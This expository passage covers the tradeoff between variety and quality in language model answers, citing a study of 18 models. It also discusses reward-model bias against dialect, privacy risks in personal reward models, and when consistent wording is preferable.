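Variety often comes with weaker answers. Liu and colleagues asked 18 models for 50 answers to each of several open-ended questions. The model with the best overall result gave 42.6 distinct answers on average, with a quality score of 3.0, while models picked at random gave 27.8 distinct answers with a score of 3.7. Choosing a suitable model for each question reduced this tradeoff, and a program trained to do so slightly outperformed the best single model. But a reward model supplied the quality scores, so if it penalized dialect, good answers in dialect would have lowered the measured quality.

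Personal reward models require personal data. A record that someone prefers replies in African American English may reveal that person's race, and a record of preferred answers on religion or politics could reveal even more. A company can keep less data if the model learns from only a few comparisons, but even a few may reveal these things.

A company could avoid keeping such records by guessing preferences from a user's name or neighbourhood, but this risks stereotyping users and would misjudge dialect speakers who prefer replies in standard English. Letting users choose a variety requires less data and less guessing.

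Some variety is also unwanted. A company whose chatbot answers customers, for example, may want the same wording every time. Developers could keep a consistent default and use these remedies where people ask for variety, such as in fiction or in replies in a particular dialect.
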